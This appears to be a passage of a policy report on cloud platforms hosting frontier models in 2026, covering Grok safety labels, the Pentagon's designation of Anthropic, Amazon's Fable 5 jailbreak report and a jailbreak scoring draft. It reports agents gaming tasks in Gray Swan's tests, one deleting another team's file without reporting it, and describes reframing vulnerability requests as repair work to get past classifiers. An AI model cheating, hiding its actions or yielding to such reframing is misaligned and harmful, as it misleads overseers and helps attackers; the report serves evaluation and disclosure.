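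xAI had by then become SpaceXAI. When it launched Grok 4.5 in July, the company had recently gone public and bought Cursor, the coding tool, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Its next model reached Amazon first. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) is dated 19 August, a week before SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Two days after the Foundry launch, AWS (2026) also made Grok 4.6 available in GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government work. Bedrock now lists Grok 4.3, 4.6 and 4.7, according to AWS's *xAI*.

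Microsoft's *grok-4.6* model card did not include the "less safe" finding when the model launched. SpaceXAI may have fixed the weaknesses, or Microsoft may not have finished its tests or may have changed what it puts on its cards. Microsoft gave no reason. It had warned customers about several Grok models in a row, so it ought to tell them if a new one has passed. Unless it does, a missing warning is poor evidence that a model is safe.

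### Gray Swan's cheating test

SpaceXAI made its strongest safety claims yet when it released Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) said the model had an entirely new set of safeguards and was better than any other model the company had tested at refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. On the company's own cybersecurity benchmark, Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky dual-use prompts while rarely blocking legitimate work.

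Gray Swan, an outside security startup, found a serious weakness of a different kind. In December it launched a public record of its own safety tests, one of which measures reward hacking, where an agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

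Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%, the lowest rate of the 20 models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok, in 62.8% of runs, but Google's Gemini 4 Neon did so in only 8.0%, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave.

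Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, and the gap between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra is far too large to be explained by a few unlucky runs. But Grok 4.7 wouldn't necessarily cheat on half of a company's everyday tasks, because 25 scenarios can't represent all office work and many ordinary tasks offer less opportunity to cheat.

These results don't contradict SpaceXAI's claims, because a model can reliably refuse to help criminals and still cut corners when working for honest customers. For a business, cutting corners may well be the more costly fault, especially since AWS describes Grok 4.7 as a model for "long-running agents". Azure's standard filters would do little to prevent it. A platform could do more by limiting what agents may delete without a person's approval, and by showing Gray Swan's figure on the page where customers choose a model.

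### Second check or commercial pressure

The delay to Grok 4 can be read as proof that a platform can act as a second check. xAI had released the model publicly without a safety report. Microsoft tested it, was dissatisfied with the results, limited access and then sold it with filters and an unflattering label. It did so even though its chief executive had earlier been enthusiastic about selling Grok. Customers who bought Grok 4 from Microsoft in September were better informed than those who had bought Grok 3 in May.

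A more cynical reading is that Microsoft offered Grok 4 because of commercial pressure, and the tests affected only the date. Microsoft wanted Foundry to offer every important model, and it put Grok 4 on sale even though it still compared badly with the others. On this reading, Microsoft waited mainly because launching a Musk chatbot in the weeks after "MechaHitler" would have been embarrassing.

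Microsoft's later Grok listings suggest that the Hitler posts, rather than poor test results, caused the 2025 delay. If poor results had caused it, similar results should have caused more delays. Microsoft also found Grok 4.20 "less safe", yet listed it the day after the date on xAI's model card. Microsoft may have had the model for weeks beforehand, so there could have been a delay that outsiders didn't see, but the only long public delay came after the Hitler posts.

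Microsoft's tests led to stricter conditions and to warnings that a careful buyer could use. The public evidence suggests that Microsoft's safety staff influenced how the company sold Grok, but had much less influence over whether it sold Grok.

Microsoft could largely settle whether the delay made Grok 4 safer by publishing its July and September results on the same tests, with and without Microsoft's filters. A large improvement would suggest that it did, while little change would mean the company was probably waiting for news coverage to die down. It would also help to know whether Microsoft set a pass mark before testing, and whether the people who approved the release had sales targets.

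A record of refusals would be stronger evidence. If Microsoft has ever refused a popular model on safety grounds while a rival cloud was selling it, its checks can override commercial pressure. It has had the opportunity to do this with Grok since June 2026, when Amazon began selling the same models. If the next Grok did badly in testing, Microsoft would have to decide whether to refuse it despite competition from Amazon. Its decision would be better evidence if there were no scandal on X to make a delay convenient.

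## Hosting Claude after the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk

In early 2026, the US Defense Department, which also calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to remove two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all host Claude and also sell to the military, so they had to work out how much of their Claude business they could keep.

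### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner platforms. Those platforms accepted a usage policy listing prohibited uses. The military version of the policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

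In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, so a use could be lawful but dangerous.

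On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to declare it a supply chain risk if it did not, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused on 26 February.

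The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped AWS from renting computers to Anthropic or selling Claude, even to civilian customers, unless AWS gave up its military work.

### What the designation means in law

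Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws. One of them, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010 and defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from such systems, which include those used for intelligence or built into weapons.

Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. Four trade groups explained in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the section applies to anything a company uses in performing a contract that the designation covers. A contractor whose engineers use Claude to write software for the Pentagon would probably be affected, even if the finished software contains no AI.

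Neither designation stops a military contractor from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's wider ban.

| Government action | What it restricted | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | A California court ruled against it |
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | A California court ruled against it |
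| Section 3252 designation | Claude in the Pentagon's national security systems | A California court ruled against it |
| Section 4713 designation | Claude in the Pentagon contracts it covers | An appeals court in Washington upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

These actions are separate from the export control directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June.

### What the platforms kept selling

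Microsoft, Google and Amazon kept Claude on sale to everyone except the Defense Department and customers working on its contracts. In a CNN report carried by KQ2, Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that Claude could stay in Microsoft 365, GitHub and Foundry. Google kept Claude on Vertex AI, and Amazon kept it on Bedrock and in GovCloud, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

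Anthropic read the designation the same way. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says the label covered only the use of Claude "as a direct part of" contracts with the department. This reading was legally sound, and it also suited the platforms because it protected nearly all their Claude sales. They needed some confidence to adopt it while Hegseth's announcement still stood.

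*Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others* (Lamba, 2026) reported on 10 March that AWS was also helping the Pentagon's suppliers move their Defense Department work from Claude to other models on its cloud. AWS could therefore comply with the designation and still earn money from those customers, while Anthropic lost the sales.

Defence work is harder to separate from other work than the platforms' statements suggest. Suppose an aircraft maker uses Claude on Bedrock for both a fighter jet and an airliner. A question about metal fatigue could concern either, and AWS normally can't tell which contract a prompt belongs to, so it has to rely on the customer to keep the two projects apart. Companies that already use several models will find this easier. Fortune (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it doesn't depend on any single AI supplier.

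### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled against all three on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

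Some of the strongest evidence came from the government's own conduct. Emil Michael, who wrote the risk assessment, was also negotiating the contract. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. It is hard to see why officials would pursue a deal or deploy Mythos if they really expected Anthropic to sabotage its models.

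The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the opposite way on section 4713. In April it refused to suspend that designation, citing an active military conflict, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude doing work the department considered authorised, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

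The courts disagreed partly over whether testing could address that fear. Once Claude is running on the military's systems, Anthropic can't change it or switch it off. It can only offer a new model, which cloud providers and the department both test before approving it. Lin noted that the government had produced no evidence that these tests would miss a deliberate flaw. But at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

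Rao had a point, because ordinary tests may never include the phrase that triggers a backdoor. But this is true of any developer's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than the others. That left the department's distrust of Anthropic. A host could help in such a dispute by showing how it looks for hidden behaviour and how often its tests find flaws that researchers have planted.

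The Washington ruling worries other suppliers too. CCIA, a technology trade group, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct could now count as a supply chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the judges for taking key definitions from a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

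On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

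### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within legal limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of technology that the military depends on.

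Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A ship's crew facing a swarm of drones could hardly wait for a company to answer the phone, which would be a good reason to buy a different model.

Anthropic accepted that the department could switch to another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. Hegseth said there were many other suppliers. The government's argument is therefore a much better reason to end the contract than to treat Anthropic as a possible saboteur.

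Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare was also partly a statement about what its product could do. A truck maker can say its truck can't safely carry ten tonnes without claiming a veto over army logistics. The comparison fits surveillance less well, because Anthropic also objected to what the law allows. A democratic government has a stronger case for deciding what surveillance should be legal, although a company can still decline to take part.

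### Who enforces the policy on a government cloud

Cloud platforms usually apply a developer's usage policy to customers through their own contracts, as Microsoft does with xAI's policy on Foundry. Customers then have to follow both companies' rules unless they negotiate an exception.

Government work can involve another company, the prime contractor, which deals directly with the Pentagon. Michael's memo referred to terms in Anthropic's contract with a prime contractor. Officials may therefore find that a contractor has accepted limits they would have refused. A platform can avoid this by showing the government the developer's policy before the sale and writing down who may approve exceptions.

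Enforcement is much harder. The two limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract. The system scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic also can't read the military's prompts, so it would have to rely on a platform, a contractor or the department to report a violation.

A platform would struggle to police the military's use of Claude. Its staff may not have permission to read classified prompts, and cutting off Claude during an operation would be the kind of interference the government fears. In practice, the Pentagon would mostly have to police itself. The limits might still make an official hesitate or give a whistleblower a rule to cite, but they offered less protection than the public fight over them implied.

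Technical safeguards work differently, because they can block a use that the contract allows. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had to work with outside partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. A host therefore needs to settle which version of a model a government customer will receive, as well as which policy applies.

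### Whether a defence contractor can side with the developer

Microsoft is the only one of the three platforms known to have supported Anthropic in court under its own name. On 10 March it asked Judge Lin to pause the designation. Microsoft (2026) described itself as a major government contractor that builds Anthropic's technology into products for the military. It complained that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given contractors no time, so they would have to start rebuilding products immediately.

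Microsoft asked for a temporary pause so that the two sides could negotiate, and said AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or put the country in a position where machines "could independently start a war". GeekWire took this as support for Anthropic on both disputed limits, but Microsoft's statement about war is much narrower than Anthropic's rule. A drone that chose and killed its own targets in a war that people had started would break Anthropic's rule without contradicting Microsoft's statement.

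Amazon and Google had large investments in Anthropic but were more cautious. The D.C. Circuit's docket up to late August lists no briefs from cloud companies. Trade associations filed briefs, as did Google and OpenAI employees acting in a personal capacity.

Defence contracts may explain some of this caution. Lin observed that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's ban by quietly denying future contracts to companies that ignored it. A company that lost a contract this way would struggle to prove why. The platforms also had less at stake than Anthropic. AWS could offer its military customers another model, whereas Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the government's measures took effect.

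Microsoft's brief shows that a large defence contractor can object publicly when a government order disrupts its products. It is weaker evidence that a platform would risk its military contracts to defend a developer's safety limits.

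## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, the government issued another order against the company, prompted by a report from Amazon. Amazon, which owned a large stake in Anthropic and sold its models, told US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The model had been on sale for two days when Amazon made the report, and by the following night Anthropic had switched it off for every customer.

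### The claims at launch

Mythos 5, the version without Fable 5's classifiers, was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Mythos 5 is better than every other model and nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic restated its case for Fable 5's safeguards in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive and to catch misuse by monitoring traffic, which is why it required customers to accept 30 days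 of data retention.

The claim of "no universal jailbreak" was careful, but it sounds more reassuring than some of the test results. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, Fable 5's model card disclosed that UK AISI had built a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The jailbreak may have been narrow, in which case both statements are true. But a customer who read only the main claim wouldn't have known that expert testers got through so quickly.

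Amazon repeated the claim to its own customers. On 9 June it announced that Fable 5 had "strong safeguards designed to make it safe for broader use", and AWS used the same words in its product notice. Two days later, Amazon warned officials about those safeguards.

### From release to shutdown

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* is the fullest account of the shutdown and relies heavily on unnamed sources from both sides. The following sequence comes from that article and Anthropic's statements (times are US Eastern).

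| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, including on Bedrock, and gives Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon calls administration officials about its report; at least five other companies also call officials that evening or the next morning |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
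| 12 June, 1pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the export control directive |
| 12 June, about 10pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets Mythos 5 return to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, and the clouds follow soon after |

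A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected.

The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) explains that under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as an export even if that person works in California. The directive therefore covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

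An export control was an odd tool for this problem. If a jailbreak made Fable 5 dangerous, it was just as dangerous when used by an American criminal, whom the order didn't cover. The order also applied to citizens of close allies. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation called it "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

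### What Amazon's researchers found

Much of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion, and she describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 and other Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to examine the code for security problems, but it complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

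A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could submit a company's code, ask for repairs and read the answers as a list of weaknesses.

Anthropic first described the finding on 12 June, saying the technique had identified a few minor flaws that people already knew about. It left out the most worrying part until 30 June, when it said that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

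By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model than Fable 5.

This is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what the technique might do with other code, because easy flaws can't reveal a difference between Fable 5 and a weaker model. If the same approach got Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, the comparison with Haiku would offer little reassurance. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but its post describes no test on harder code, and the company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

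### The safety margin

The disagreement over Amazon's finding comes largely from the way Anthropic sets its classifiers. In the technical notes it published after the model's return, Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four groups:

- **Prohibited:** work that mostly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware.
- **High-risk dual use:** work that security professionals do but attackers also need, such as developing exploits.
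- **Low-risk dual use:** work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding flaws that other models can already find.
- **Benign:** everyday work such as debugging and repairing known flaws.

Anthropic wants the classifiers to block everything prohibited or high-risk. They also block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic accepts this because a classifier that allows only requests that look clearly safe is less likely to miss a dangerous one. The company calls this buffer the safety margin.

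Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and dangerous requests nearly always score above 60. Because the classifier sometimes scores a dangerous request too low, the company blocks everything above 30 instead of everything above 60. The requests that score between 30 and 60 form the safety margin, and most of them are harmless.

Suppose a user rewords a request that would have scored 40 so that it scores 25. The user has bypassed the classifier but gained only something that was probably harmless. If another user rewords a request for ransomware so that its score falls from 95 to 25, the classifier has failed in the same way, but the jailbreak is far more serious.

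Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* criticised this figure as missing the point. A person who uses Fable 5 to write memos may never see a block, while a security engineer could see many in a day.

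Anthropic believed that Amazon had only entered the margin. Officials believed that a model with Mythos's abilities had done something its developer had designed it to refuse. Both descriptions are fair. A wide margin makes this kind of dispute more likely, because people outside the company see only the refusal and can't tell whether Anthropic considers the request dangerous or is just being cautious. The wider the margin, the more often someone will get past it and report a jailbreak, even though the average jailbreak matters less.

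The exploit fits Anthropic's explanation less well. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says in its notes that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Haiku 4.5 can also write this demonstration, which is far from a working weapon. Even so, Fable 5 probably should have refused to write it, and Anthropic's description of the episode as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is generous.

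### Fix, pause or carry on

The administration blamed Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated and was "overly confident". The source said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. CNAS noted that officials described the company behind the report as a "highly credible trusted partner".

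Anthropic said it had very little information to act on. The caller who set the 90-minute deadline mentioned a national security threat but gave no details, according to Axios' Anthropic source. The letter that followed gave no specifics either, and Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses and applying that standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

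An administration official replied that other models were not a national security threat because none had reached the level of Mythos, so the standard would not apply to them. Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is unmatched at hacking supports this argument. But the argument holds only if the jailbreak gave access to some of Mythos's special abilities, and the examples in Amazon's report did not show that.

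Anthropic probably couldn't have fixed the problem that Friday, because it had to train a new classifier. But it could have paused Fable 5, since it switched the model off within about five hours of receiving the letter. A short voluntary pause would have been reasonable if officials had agreed to share their evidence in return. The two sides could then have run Amazon's examples on weaker models together. Officials would have learned much of what they found out over the next two weeks, using only the report and models already on general sale.

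Moussouris saw no reason to pause. In her view, the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders is find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and Fable 5 had done that. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when an international export control agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, added rules on "intrusion software" that were broad enough to cover ordinary defensive work. She then spent years on the US expert group that negotiated exemptions.

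Her opinion deserves weight because she had read the report. She also told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but she wrote that her colleagues in the industry had not read the report. Their letter is strong evidence that defenders valued the model, but weaker evidence of what Amazon had found.

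Politics may have made the government's response harsher. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her had worsened tensions. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and asked whether the order was really based on objective security concerns. Hostility can't be the whole explanation, though, because officials acted after calls from at least six companies.

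### Why Amazon called

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the Treasury Secretary that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that Amazon doesn't discuss the details. This implies that officials asked for Amazon's opinion, whereas Axios' sources said that Amazon called them. Both may be true if the two sides spoke more than once.

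It is also unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic before calling Washington, and there is no public evidence that it sent Anthropic the report first. Kahn reported three days after the order that nobody outside the companies knew when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic, or why it had tested the safeguards. Moussouris wrote that nobody expected an export control when Anthropic shared the report with her, so Anthropic probably had it before the order arrived. But The Atlantic called the document "the White House's report", so Anthropic could have got its copy from officials.

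If Amazon began testing Fable 5 on its release day, Anthropic had two days' warning at most. People who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker 90 days to fix it before telling the public. Amazon didn't break that custom, because it called officials privately, but the call had a much larger effect than most public disclosures do.

Amazon may have doubted that Anthropic would act quickly. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, has long reported jailbreaks to AI developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he complains that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own deadlines and don't promise to fix anything. Anthropic did dispute the severity of Amazon's finding. But Amazon was a major shareholder and a host of the model, so it had far more influence over Anthropic than most researchers do.

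Any explanation of Amazon's motives is conjecture. Genuine alarm fits the facts well, because the call put Amazon's sales of Fable 5 and the value of its stake in Anthropic at risk, and other companies were worried enough to call too. A wish to stay on good terms with the government also fits, since Amazon sells cloud services to federal agencies and its spokesperson stressed its role as their adviser. A plan to damage a competitor is less likely. Amazon's own Nova models compete with Claude, but Amazon stood to lose more from a weaker Anthropic than Nova could plausibly gain.

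If Amazon's leaders thought Fable 5 threatened national security, they could have stopped selling it on Bedrock that Thursday night. There is no public sign that they did, and Bedrock customers lost the model only after Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access. Calling officials made sense, because a pause on Bedrock would have left Fable 5 running on Anthropic's own service and on other clouds, but it is harder to explain why Amazon kept selling the model in the meantime. Perhaps the people who called officials were not in close contact with those who ran the Bedrock catalogue.

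Amazon's financial stake did not stop it from raising concerns, but it raised them with the government and not with its customers, who learned of them from the press. A bank using Fable 5 on Bedrock that Thursday had only the reassuring launch announcement to rely on.

### The return

Mythos 5 came back first, although it was the less protected model. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Anthropic to restore it to a small group of trusted defenders, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had few users and the government could approve them individually, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

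Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search proactively for security problems, report malicious use to the government and contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have staff monitor for jailbreak reports around the clock.

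The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The figure covers only this one technique, and attackers can invent variations that the classifier was not trained on.

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the export control. If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, the department's specialists thought highly even of the old safeguards, which had prompted the shutdown. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) later found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 for less than an estimated $14,000, while two competing models were each jailbroken for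 under $300.

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days users complained that Fable 5 restricted their coding work more than before and refused basic questions about biology. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives a similar first-hand example, in which a classifier interrupted a search for recent research on jailbreaks and switched the user from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

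Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was apparently too pessimistic about the fix, at least for the exact technique in the report, but right about the effect on defenders. In July she was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

In AWS's public statement on the return of Fable 5, its security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote that the company considers its responsibilities to "the Internet and society as a whole", as well as to its customers, when it releases models. She argued that defenders need time to protect their systems before attackers get abilities like those of Mythos. She considered Fable 5's new guardrails sufficient because the model reasoned much better than its predecessors without giving adversaries significant new capabilities.

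AWS had some basis for this endorsement because its own red team had worked on the new protections. But the statement doesn't mention Amazon's report, Jassy's call or why Fable 5 had been missing from Bedrock, and it gives no test results. Customers couldn't learn from it what had worried Amazon in June or how AWS had checked that the problem was gone.

Herzog also welcomed Anthropic's commitments on how fast it would respond to reported problems, and said that handling such problems properly after release was as important as improving the guardrails. This may be a hint that Amazon had been unhappy with Anthropic's response in June, which would fit the administration's complaint.

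### A score for jailbreaks

The two sides had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published a draft in early July. The idea came from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

Under the draft, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than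 the one below.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, while a standard database attack found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

Amazon's finding shows how the scoring works and where it can go wrong. The table compares two readings of the finding. The first counts only the examples in the report. The second assumes the same approach would also get Fable 5 to find difficult flaws that weaker models miss, which nobody has shown publicly.

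| Criterion | Only Amazon's examples count | The approach also works on difficult flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models could do the same | High, perhaps the maximum of 4 |
| Breadth | No score needed | Above zero, because it worked on more than one flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | No score needed | Moderate: the wording is simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps |
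| Discoverability | No score needed | High, because a user could find it by accident |
| Result | CJS-0 | Much higher |

Under the draft rules, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so Anthropic's replication on weaker models would be enough to settle the matter. Officials could give the same jailbreak a very high score if they doubted the replication. The scoring system therefore wouldn't have ended the June dispute, but with it both sides would have seen what they disagreed about and which test to run next.

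The discoverability score is also unclear. The draft gives a zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and the full score to one so simple that it is effectively public. Before the press described it, Amazon's technique arguably met both criteria.

A jailbreak's score can also fall while the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. Scoring jailbreaks this way is sensible, but it requires someone to keep checking what other models can do.

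Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that a jailbreak relies on a basic ability and has no quick fix. Moussouris described Amazon's finding in almost the same way, but she meant this as proof that the behaviour was harmless.

CNAS proposed its own four criteria a few days before Anthropic did. The two sets overlap heavily, but CNAS also asks whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange or throughout a long task that the model carries out as an agent. This is useful because an attacker gains more from a jailbreak that keeps working for hours. CNAS wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to run the process, reproducing each reported jailbreak and testing it on models from across the industry.

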